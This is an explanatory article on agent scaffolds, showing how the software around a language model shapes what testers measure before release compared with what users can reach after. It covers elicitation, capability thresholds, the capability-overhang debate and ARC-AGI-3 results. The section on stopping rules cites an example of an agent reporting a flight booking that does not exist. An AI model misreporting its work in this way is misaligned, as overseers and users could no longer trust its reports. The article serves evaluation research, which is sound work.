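# Ready-made agent scaffolds and the capability of newly released AI models

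## Models, scaffolds and tests before release

A large language model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models, is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt at a time, keeps no memory between calls, and cannot open files or run programs. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that acts on a computer over many steps, by wrapping it in software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act.

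Many practitioners say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), separates the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that a model works from) from the harness (the code that calls the model, runs its tools and ends the run). The distinction matters mostly to people who train models. Both layers together affect what a model can do once people have it, so "scaffold" can stand for everything around the model here.

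### One task through the loop

A programmer might use a scaffold to fix a small problem in a calendar program. The code is kept in a repository, a folder of files together with their history. The repository also contains tests, short programs that each check one behaviour, and one of them has begun to fail. The programmer starts the scaffold in that folder and types "fix the failing tests", the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and Codex is OpenAI's counterpart. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes what passes between the scaffold and the model.

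The scaffold first assembles a prompt for the model. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model receives this as a sequence of tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text) and generates a reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. For the failing test, the first reply would probably name the shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and give the command that runs the tests.

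The model only generates the tool call. The scaffold reads it, runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the output to the prompt. The next request to the model therefore contains everything in the first, plus the tool call and its result.

If the output shows that the program accepted 29 February in a non-leap year, the model's second reply might be a search for the file that handles dates, and its third a request to read that file. The model then edits the file and runs the tests again. Each step is a new call to the model with a longer prompt. If the test still fails, the scaffold adds the new error message to the history and the model can try something else. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, only a message such as "I corrected the leap-year rule", and control returns to the programmer.

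This stopping rule depends on the model's own output. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the run stops when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more context, even if that judgement is wrong. People who test agents therefore check the files or database afterwards as well as the closing message. In an example from Anthropic, an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

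The prompt also keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request. Some part of the scaffold has to keep the history within that limit. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study how scaffolds affect performance, give a detailed list of what such software manages, which comes down to roughly six parts:

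- The loop calls the model, carries out its tool calls and stops when a reply contains none or when the run reaches a limit on cost or steps.
- Tools let the model act, through a shell, a file editor, web search or a connection to some outside service.
- Context and memory management settles what the model receives at each call, what the scaffold shortens or drops, and what it stores for later sessions.
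- Instructions set out how to work, from general rules to written guides for one kind of task.
- Checking covers test runs, steps in which the model criticises its own work, and procedures that generate several answers and pick one.
- Calls to further models pass a piece of the job to another model, or to a second copy of the same one, which works in its own context window and sends back a summary.

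None of these parts alters the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that the term "scaffolding" usually excludes methods that change a model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A scaffold changes only what the model has to work with, but over a long task it can change a great deal of that. When Claude Code's context window fills up, the software replaces the conversation with a summary and continues, a process called compaction. Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but can lose detailed instructions from early in the session, so the company advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. Codex also compacts the conversation once it passes a set number of tokens. Hours into a job, the model is therefore working from what the summary kept, and a careless summary could make it fail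 at a task it would have completed with a better one.

### Who builds scaffolds

The companies that train models also build scaffolds for them. The leading examples are Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, and Anthropic offers the loop inside Claude Code as a package that other developers can use to build their own agents, choosing the tools, permissions and cost limits.

Independent companies also build scaffolds. Cursor sells a coding agent that, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, supports every major frontier model as well as Cursor's own. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor engineers Heule and Katz describe a common structure that fits any model, with settings they adjust for each one.

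Other scaffolds are open source, so anyone may copy and change their code. One is OpenHands, a general agent. Another, mini-SWE-agent, comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents must fix real bugs reported by users of public software. In *mini-swe-agent*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI, the developers say the agent's core is about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is the shell, and each step adds to its history. It doesn't compact that history or call helpers.

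A plain scaffold is a minimal agent, usually a single loop with a few basic tools, that nobody has tuned to a particular model or task. Plain scaffolds are useful for comparing models because differences in score then come from the models and not from how skilfully the software was built. SWE-bench keeps a separate leaderboard for this purpose, with every model run in mini-SWE-agent under the same configuration. The maintainers make general repairs and clarify the prompt but do not tune the set-up to raise scores. This kind of comparison doesn't show how far a model could get with more help.

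Putting a new model into an existing scaffold can take very little work. A Claude Code user can switch between Claude models by typing /model. OpenHands' *LLM settings* offers a menu of providers and models, and a user whose model is missing can type in its name and the address of the service that runs it. OpenHands users can also switch models during a conversation, which keeps the history and sends the next step to the new model. In Codex, the address for requests is a line in a settings file, so Codex can work with any service that accepts requests in the same format. The developers of mini-SWE-agent say it runs with "literally any model", since it does not need the special format that most providers use for tool calls.

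A model can run in a scaffold without running well. When Cursor gets early access to a new model, Heule and Katz start from the scaffold settings of the closest existing model and then spend weeks adapting them. Other teams may be faster. Anthropic believes that a company with its own automated tests can move to a stronger model in days, while one without them faces weeks of checking. Each new model is therefore available within minutes of release in software tuned for its predecessors, and in better-fitted software later, or on the same day if the builder had early access.

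### What happens before release

Long before any of these users can reach a new model, its developer has been testing it. A test of an agent consists of a task, a number of attempts and a grader, which is a rule or a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The testers also have to pick a scaffold, since without one the model cannot attempt the task at all. It follows that a score belongs to a pair. As Anthropic puts it, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the scaffold and the model "working together". (The same document uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the machinery that hands out the tasks and adds up the scores.)

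The time for this work is limited by the release date or the arrival of the next model. Developers usually publish the results in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes a system card as a technical report on how an AI system was developed, evaluated and deployed. Outside groups also test some models. Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low for Claude Fable 5.1 because, it said, the model remained well below the company's human researchers. It reported that tests by the research group METR were consistent with this. Outside access varies from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Claude Mythos 5, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1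 before release.

Some of these results show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the level labeled Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI says this means that "with the right tools and access" the model can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. The company responded by encrypting the model's stored files and introducing stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's work, including its written reasoning. Before the launch, it had also announced that only a group of testers would at first get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity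 abilities. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a large increase in capabilities, it kept the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

OpenAI's description of the danger assumes a model with the right tools, so a tester who wants to know whether a model has crossed that threshold has to supply those tools or guess their effect. The tools can also change after the card is published. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

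### Why a failure proves less than a success

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computation or further training. AISafety.info gives two reasons to include it in safety testing. The first is that users will build scaffolds to make a model more powerful after its release, whether or not the developer did. The second is that dangerous abilities are hard to bring out with prompts alone.

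An agent's success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than its failure. If the agent completes a task and the grader is sound, the model can do that task, at least sometimes and with that much help. If the agent fails, the model may lack the ability, but the scaffold may also have lacked a tool, lost a vital detail in compaction or cut the run short, or the test itself may be faulty. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. In its example, a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it wrong.

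Chance can also cause a test to miss a capability. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in twenty and the attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of recording no successes. That result is close enough to the truth for a customer who needs reliable service, but it is badly misleading if the worry is an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs one success.

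The same reasoning applies to the choice of scaffold. A model's best result on a task is its highest success rate across all existing scaffolds. Testers try a few scaffolds and report the highest rate they find, which, luck and grading errors aside, cannot exceed that best result. Trying more scaffolds can only narrow the gap, which is why Gundlach and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to know a system's maximum capability run the model in several and take the best score. Someone who wants to know how it will perform in ordinary use should instead test it in the scaffold that people will actually use. A pre-release test that relies on one plain scaffold fully measures neither maximum capability nor ordinary performance, though it may come close to both if scaffolds turn out to matter little.

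The release of a new model is a chance to measure how much scaffolds matter, because people can then run the model in existing scaffolds that many others have spent months or years refining. The questions are whether the model shows more capability in these scaffolds than it did in tests before release and, if so, how much more and on which tasks.

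## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Testing the claim requires stating it as a quantity. Let C(m, s) be the score of model m in scaffold s, which is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that the pair completes within a fixed budget.

Let T stand for the scaffolds that testers tried before release, and E for all the scaffolds that users can get on release day. The testers' best result is the largest C(m, s) they found in T, while users can reach the largest C(m, s) in E. So:

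> release-day gap = (max of C(m, s) over E) − (max of C(m, s) over T)

After release, people build new scaffolds and retune old ones, and E grows into a larger collection, E′:

> later gain = (max of C(m, s) over E′) − (max of C(m, s) over E)

If the testers' best result was 40%, the best scaffold available at release gives 75%, and a scaffold from six months later gives 80%, then the release-day gap is 35 points and the later gain is 5. The release-day gap can be negative only if the testers had a scaffold that users lack. This does happen, and a developer with a good private scaffold may get better results before release than anyone outside gets afterwards.

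E has no sharp boundary. It clearly includes a program that needs only the new model's name in a settings file, but many cases are harder to classify. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through the same tests, scored Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results. The team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted them within days about a scaffold built on Claude Code that did far better than theirs, especially once they had fixed some grading errors. Claude Code was older than the model, so some of that improvement looks like a release-day gap. Carlini's scaffold was an updated one, so some of it may be later gain, and the part that came from fixing the grading errors is neither.

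Users also differ in how hard they try. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation by the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but states that there is no clear stopping point because further improvement is always possible. The release-day gap is easier to handle in this respect, since testers can at least list the scaffolds that exist on a given date.

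Taking the highest score also introduces a statistical error. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Their scores will vary by about five points by chance, and the highest of the ten will average nearly 58%. Comparing that figure with one tester's single run will show a gap of about eight points on average, even though the scaffolds are equally good. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the best scaffold on one set of runs and scoring it on fresh ones.

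### When a gap is a surprise

The following scores are invented. An old model and a new one attempt the same tasks, first in a plain scaffold and then in a rich one with more tools, better memory and a checking step.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| New model | 40% | 75% | 35 points |

Testers who ran the new model only in the plain scaffold would report 40%, and the release-day gap would be 35 points. They could have predicted 15 of those points by running the old model in both scaffolds a month earlier. Adding that 15-point gain to the new model's plain score gives a forecast of 55%. The remaining 20 points are the interaction, the amount by which the scaffold helps the new model more than it helped the old one.

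If the rich scaffold had taken the new model to exactly 55%, the scaffold effect would still be large, and a tester who published only the 40% score would still have misled people. If a developer had promised safeguards at 50%, the model would have passed that threshold on release day without any interaction, but the testers would have had everything they needed to predict it. A large scaffold effect is therefore not enough to support the claim that new models hold hidden capability, because testers would be surprised only if there were an interaction or they had ignored a gain they could have looked up.

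Some forecasts already take public scaffolds into account. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives two sets of predictions, one based on results from a simple scaffold and one that also includes the best public results. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-fixing benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. A tester who knew those two numbers would expect a successor's score in a simple scaffold to be well below what users could get.

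### The choice of scale

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how one measures a gain. If the new model in the invented example instead went from 40% to 58%, the scaffold would help it slightly more in percentage points, 18 against 15, but less as a ratio, since 58 is 1.45 times 40 while 35 is 1.75 times 20.

A third measure is the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 75% means odds of 3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are useful because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. A one-point gain from 98% to 99% halves the failures and roughly doubles the odds, while a one-point gain from 50% to 51% changes the odds very little.

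On the log-odds scale, the rich scaffold lifts the old model by 0.77 (from −1.39 to −0.62). It lifts the new model by 0.73 if the new model reaches 58%, so the extra gain has disappeared. If the new model reaches 75%, the lift is 1.50, about twice the old one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with tests of two treatments at once, sets out the interaction on all three scales, and its formulas give these values for the two examples:

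| New model, plain to rich | Difference in points gained | Ratio of the two ratios | Ratio of the two odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 75% | +20 | 1.07 | 2.09 |
| 40% to 58% | +3 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A value of 0 in the points column, or 1 in the others, means no interaction. The jump to 75% is larger than it would be with no interaction on any of the scales, while the jump to 58% is larger only in points.

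When two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical research. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the scores can therefore nearly always report an interaction. A change of scale can also make some interactions vanish, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes. Researchers should name the scale before they run the test. Log-odds seem better for testing whether a scaffold suits new models unusually well, and points seem better for testing whether a model has passed a threshold stated in points.

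Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal, where one model leads another in one scaffold but trails it in a second. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a near-reversal on retail customer-service tasks, with GPT-4o tying Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold and finishing behind it in another. The gap between two Claude models also varied by scaffold. Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku by one task in each of three scaffolds and by three tasks in a fourth, which included worked examples. This variation is relevant evidence, but it is weak because the lead grew by only two tasks.

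### The two-by-two test

The smallest experiment that can test the claim has the four cells shown in the first table. Testers pair an old model and a new one with a plain scaffold and a rich one, and run each pairing several times on the same tasks with the same budget. They save the exact version of the rich scaffold before the new model comes out. The interaction is the new model's gain from switching to the rich scaffold minus the old model's gain. If it is near zero, users got only the gain they could have expected from the old model's results.

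Most published comparisons leave out at least one cell. A leaderboard that fixes a single scaffold has the two plain cells, so it can rank models only in that scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this a locked-harness protocol and accept it as valid within that limit. They propose a factorial protocol, which varies both models and scaffolds and reports how much of the spread in scores comes from models, from scaffolds and from the interaction between them. They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, scaffolds and the interaction together account for more of the spread than models do. That could be true even with no interaction, in which case a new model's score in an old scaffold could be predicted from the separate effects of the model and the scaffold.

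The interaction's share of the variance can also understate its importance here. *MedicalHarness* (2026) breaks each score into an overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction. For the invented scores, the average is 42.5, the new model adds 15 and the rich scaffold adds 12.5. These sum to 70, and the interaction supplies the other 5 points of the actual score, 75. The interaction raises or lowers the score by 5 points in each of the four cells, and the difference between the two gains combines all four, so it is 20 points. The model accounts for 55% of the total variance, the scaffold for 38% and the interaction for 6%. In this example the interaction makes up more than half of the release-day gap, but a reader who saw only the 6% would probably conclude that interactions can be ignored.

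Interactions also take a lot of data to detect, because the errors of four scores add up. With 100 tasks per cell and independent scores, the standard error on the 20-point interaction is about 9 points, so the interaction would be barely distinguishable from chance. An interaction of 3 points would need nearly 4,000 tasks per cell. Running the same tasks in every cell helps, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out, but modest interactions will mostly be undetectable on small benchmarks.

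### What can distort the comparison

A rich scaffold often uses more computation than a plain one. It may generate several answers and choose one, or retry after a failure. In those cases, a plain scaffold allowed more computation would gain some of the same advantage. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varies the number of tokens a model may use in one simple scaffold, with compaction and repeated submissions. More tokens helped little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so the advantage from extra computation depends on the task. A fair test gives every combination of model and scaffold the same token limit or reports scores at several limits. METR (2024) gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task when it compared scaffolds around GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and found that scores had levelled off by that point.

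Tuning to the benchmark is harder to see. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports that the best SWE-bench scaffolds often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. These prompts help on that benchmark but may be of little use elsewhere. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a worse case from earlier work, in which the official example-based agent for τ-bench loaded demonstrations that overlapped with the test questions. New models could exploit such help better than old ones, producing an interaction that is not evidence about ordinary use. METR avoided this problem by using tasks that it had not used to develop its agents.

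Researchers may also put more effort into scaffolding one model than another. METR did most of its scaffold work on GPT-4 agents, then applied the same techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it warned that the older model might have done better with equal attention. This unequal effort makes a scaffold seem to favour the newer model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points to the same imbalance in work by Kwa and colleagues on time horizons (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time). Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the rest.

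People also make two simpler mistakes. They compare a developer's score on one set of tasks with a user's score on another, perhaps an easier subset, and call the difference a gap. Or they credit an existing scaffold with a result that its builders reached only after weeks of adjusting it to the new model, when that result belongs to the later gain. Public write-ups seldom include how much the scaffold changed between the first run and the published score, so a copy saved before the model's release is very useful.

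### Gains measured in training computation

Well before anyone proposed such tests, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew at release how much the model could do, and that users would find out over the following years. A capability overhang is capability that a system already has, or could have with existing means, but that nobody has yet seen or used. It is broader than the release-day gap because it includes abilities that no current scaffold brings out.

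Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a size on such gains. They surveyed improvements that people make after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on selected data. The difficulty was that each improvement had its own benchmark, and ten points on a mathematics test are not the same as ten points on a quiz. They therefore converted every gain into training computation:

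1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation K and measure its score without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate K′, the training computation that a model would need to reach that higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide K′ by K. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Davidson and colleagues could often find only a lower bound for the gain, by looking for a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it. In one case, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS explores many possible programs as branches of a tree, tests them and follows the promising ones. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10. LATS also used about 80 times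 as much computation per problem as a single direct answer, so the improvement shifted much of the computation from training to use.

Most of the improvements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and, as they point out, inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. The method also breaks down when more training would barely raise the score, because the estimated gain then becomes enormous. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, their fitted curve gave a 1.2-million-fold gain, which they treat as implausible.

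The method has a more basic limit for agent scaffolds, because a model without tools cannot browse the web or run a program, however much computation went into training it. K′ therefore does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, as the two-by-two test does.

Their survey does give a reason to expect an interaction. Larger models often gained more than smaller ones. Asking a model to reason step by step helped big models most, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. A scaffold might therefore add little until a model that can use it is released. Zhang and colleagues describe a mechanism that could have the opposite effect. In their account, a scaffold that makes a model check its work helps most when the model is often confident and wrong. If new models make fewer such errors, that scaffold will help them less than it helped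 older ones. Theory alone does not establish whether newer models gain more or less from scaffolds, and the answer may well differ between a checking step and a set of tools.

The later gain has been no easier to forecast. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel extended the survey for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Among other things, nobody knew how well different improvements combine.

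### The dispute over hidden capability

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2023 that open work on agents would make later jumps in capability smaller. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could suddenly add a lot of capability. He compared neglected agent research to dry tinder, and argued that work done now would use up the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. He considered the later time more valuable because researchers and governments would by then be studying more dangerous systems. He was unsure whether deliberately speeding up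 agents was a good idea, but much more confident about publishing what existing agents could do.

Gabriel Alfour argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* (2025) that companies rush to train the next model before they understand the current one, so untapped capability accumulates. Many safety policies require an action when a model's measured capability reaches a set level. If the measurement lags behind what better prompts and scaffolds could bring out, the model may be far past that level by the time testers see it get there. A safety test would be reassuring only if the testers were better at elicitation than the researchers of the next two, five or ten years.

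Readers of the essay raised several objections. One thought the overhang had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because companies now train models extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. This training brings out much of the capability that outsiders once had to find with clever prompts. The same reader made exceptions for messy work whose results are hard to check and for very large spending on computation, which might preview models six to twelve months away. These exceptions matter because a scaffold supplies what such training may not have covered.

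Another reader pointed to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with a minimal scaffold and only a command-line tool, against 74% for the higher published result. This seven-point gap is small beside the 29 points between the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores, but the higher result still has about a fifth fewer failures. The comparison covers only one model on one kind of task, which developers train for heavily. Without an older model tested in the same two scaffolds, it cannot show whether the choice of scaffold matters more or less for newer models.

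The best-documented objection is that waiting for a better model gained more than working on scaffolds. The evidence is a METR experiment with 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30%, so OpenAI's further training had added about 25 points. METR then gave the June version more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance. Two public agents of the time, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain toolkit, did worse than METR's basic scaffold, so switching to either would not have raised the score. However, METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and the models and public scaffolds of 2023 are weak by present standards. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the rough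 size of these gains in 2023, but poor evidence of their size today.

Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that people keep underestimating it. He added that failing to think of an untapped use today proves little, since three years of practice had already taught everyone new uses. This is a fair warning about later gains, but it has less force for release day, when the scaffolds already exist and someone can run them. A reader in the same discussion proposed a sharper check, asking whether the best models of six, twelve or eighteen months earlier could match current ones if given the most help available.

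Alfour also described a dilemma for the groups that test models. If they elicit poorly, they miss capabilities and create false confidence, and if they elicit well in public, they help everyone make the models stronger. The dilemma mostly doesn't apply to scaffolds that are already public, because a tester who runs one before release gives attackers no technique they lacked. It still applies when testers have to invent something better to find out what the model can do. A public scaffold adds to E, so it can widen the gap between what testers saw and what users can do, but only until testers download it and run the new model in it. Testers can't do this with a private scaffold, so its effect on the model may be known only to its owner.

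## How a scaffold raises performance, shown on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for AI. Many teams have run the same few models on these games in very different scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold affects scores much more than it does on SWE-bench. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, has scored 13% on the public games in one scaffold and 100% in another.

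Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo and a click. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. Clearing a level loads the next one, which usually adds to the rules. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games in three sets: 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

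The score compares the agent's efficiency with that of people who saw the game for the first time. If a typical successful human needed h actions to clear a level and the agent needed a, the level scores

> (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a level that the agent never clears scores zero.

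Only moves in the game count as actions. The model loses no points for reasoning, writing programs or searching files, however long this takes. A scaffold that shifts work from the game into a program therefore has an advantage here that it might not have in a test that counted time or money.

ARC Prize's official scaffold was very simple and had no tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should win, asked for one action at a time, and said that the model's reply would be carried over to the next turn. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, the highest of four leading models.

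### What forgetting costs

Later models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their recorded runs in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did but never worked out the rule behind it. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model, which it thought had trouble condensing its observations into any theory.

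OpenAI staff found another cause when they studied GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), much of the confusion came from the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. One of the public games involves a bucket that the player can turn and dip in paint. In a game like that, forgetting does its damage in stages:

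1. The model presses a key, sees the bucket turn, and reasons privately that the bucket's direction decides which part of the picture gets painted. It plans to turn the bucket twice and then dip it.
2. The scaffold passes the next move to the game and discards the reasoning. At the following call, the model receives the past moves and its brief notes, but not the plan or the argument for it.
3. The model has to interpret the game again. This takes many tokens, and it may arrive at a different theory or press a key to test something it had already established. Every such press raises a, and the score falls with the square.
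4. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the oldest boards disappear. A board takes at least 4,096 characters, so no more than about 42 fit. By the later levels, which count most, the model may have lost the very moves that taught it the rules.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One retained the private reasoning between actions, and the other replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to restart its reasoning at each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It did not report separate scores for the two settings, so how much each contributed is unknown.

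This also changes how to interpret ARC Prize's earlier replays. A player that keeps reconsidering which game it is playing may be unable to settle on a theory, or it may have settled on one and then lost the reasoning behind it. The replays could not show which.

### One model, two scaffolds

ARC Prize responded by testing both ways. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation ran it on the semi-private games in the standard scaffold and in a second one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

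| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

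The choice of scaffold mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra with no reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

The score in the bottom row rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model that does no private reasoning has little for the adapter to retain. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping and compacting the conversation itself. Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard scaffold with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the standard scaffold does carry forward. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and under its policy each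 score comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

OpenAI had published the effect of the two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks before Astra came out, so a tester could have forecast Astra's score as in the two-by-two test. At maximum effort, the settings raised Sol's score by 25 points. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives about 88%, and doing the addition in log-odds gives 87%. Astra scored 98.6%, about 11 points more than either forecast. This is some evidence of an interaction, but it isn't strong, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with its own version of the settings, while ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games.

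The adapter's scores for the next models are too close to 100% to be evidence about interactions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for the same model in the standard scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% on the results page and, according to another post by Mowshowitz, 79% in the standard scaffold. The results page doesn't label the scaffold, but the higher figure for each model is presumably the adapter's.

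### Searchable logs and programs

Retained reasoning and compaction still leave the model with a summary of its past. A scaffold can instead keep the full record outside the context window and give the model tools to search it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea almost in isolation. It starts with an ordinary coding agent playing the games, using Codex for GPT models and Claude Code for Claude models, and adds only a text file in which the scaffold records every board, action and outcome.

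With GPT-5.5, the ordinary agent scored 24.0% on the public games and the agent with the log scored 41.2%. The 24.0% may be more striking, because the same model had scored only 0.43% in the standard scaffold, though on the semi-private games. Codex, in roughly the form programmers already had, therefore added over 20 points before anyone gave it a feature for long games.

Fox and colleagues also removed tools to see which ones the log depended on:

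| Tools for GPT-5.5 with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Plus text search | 27.2% |
| Plus Python | 38.3% |
| Plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

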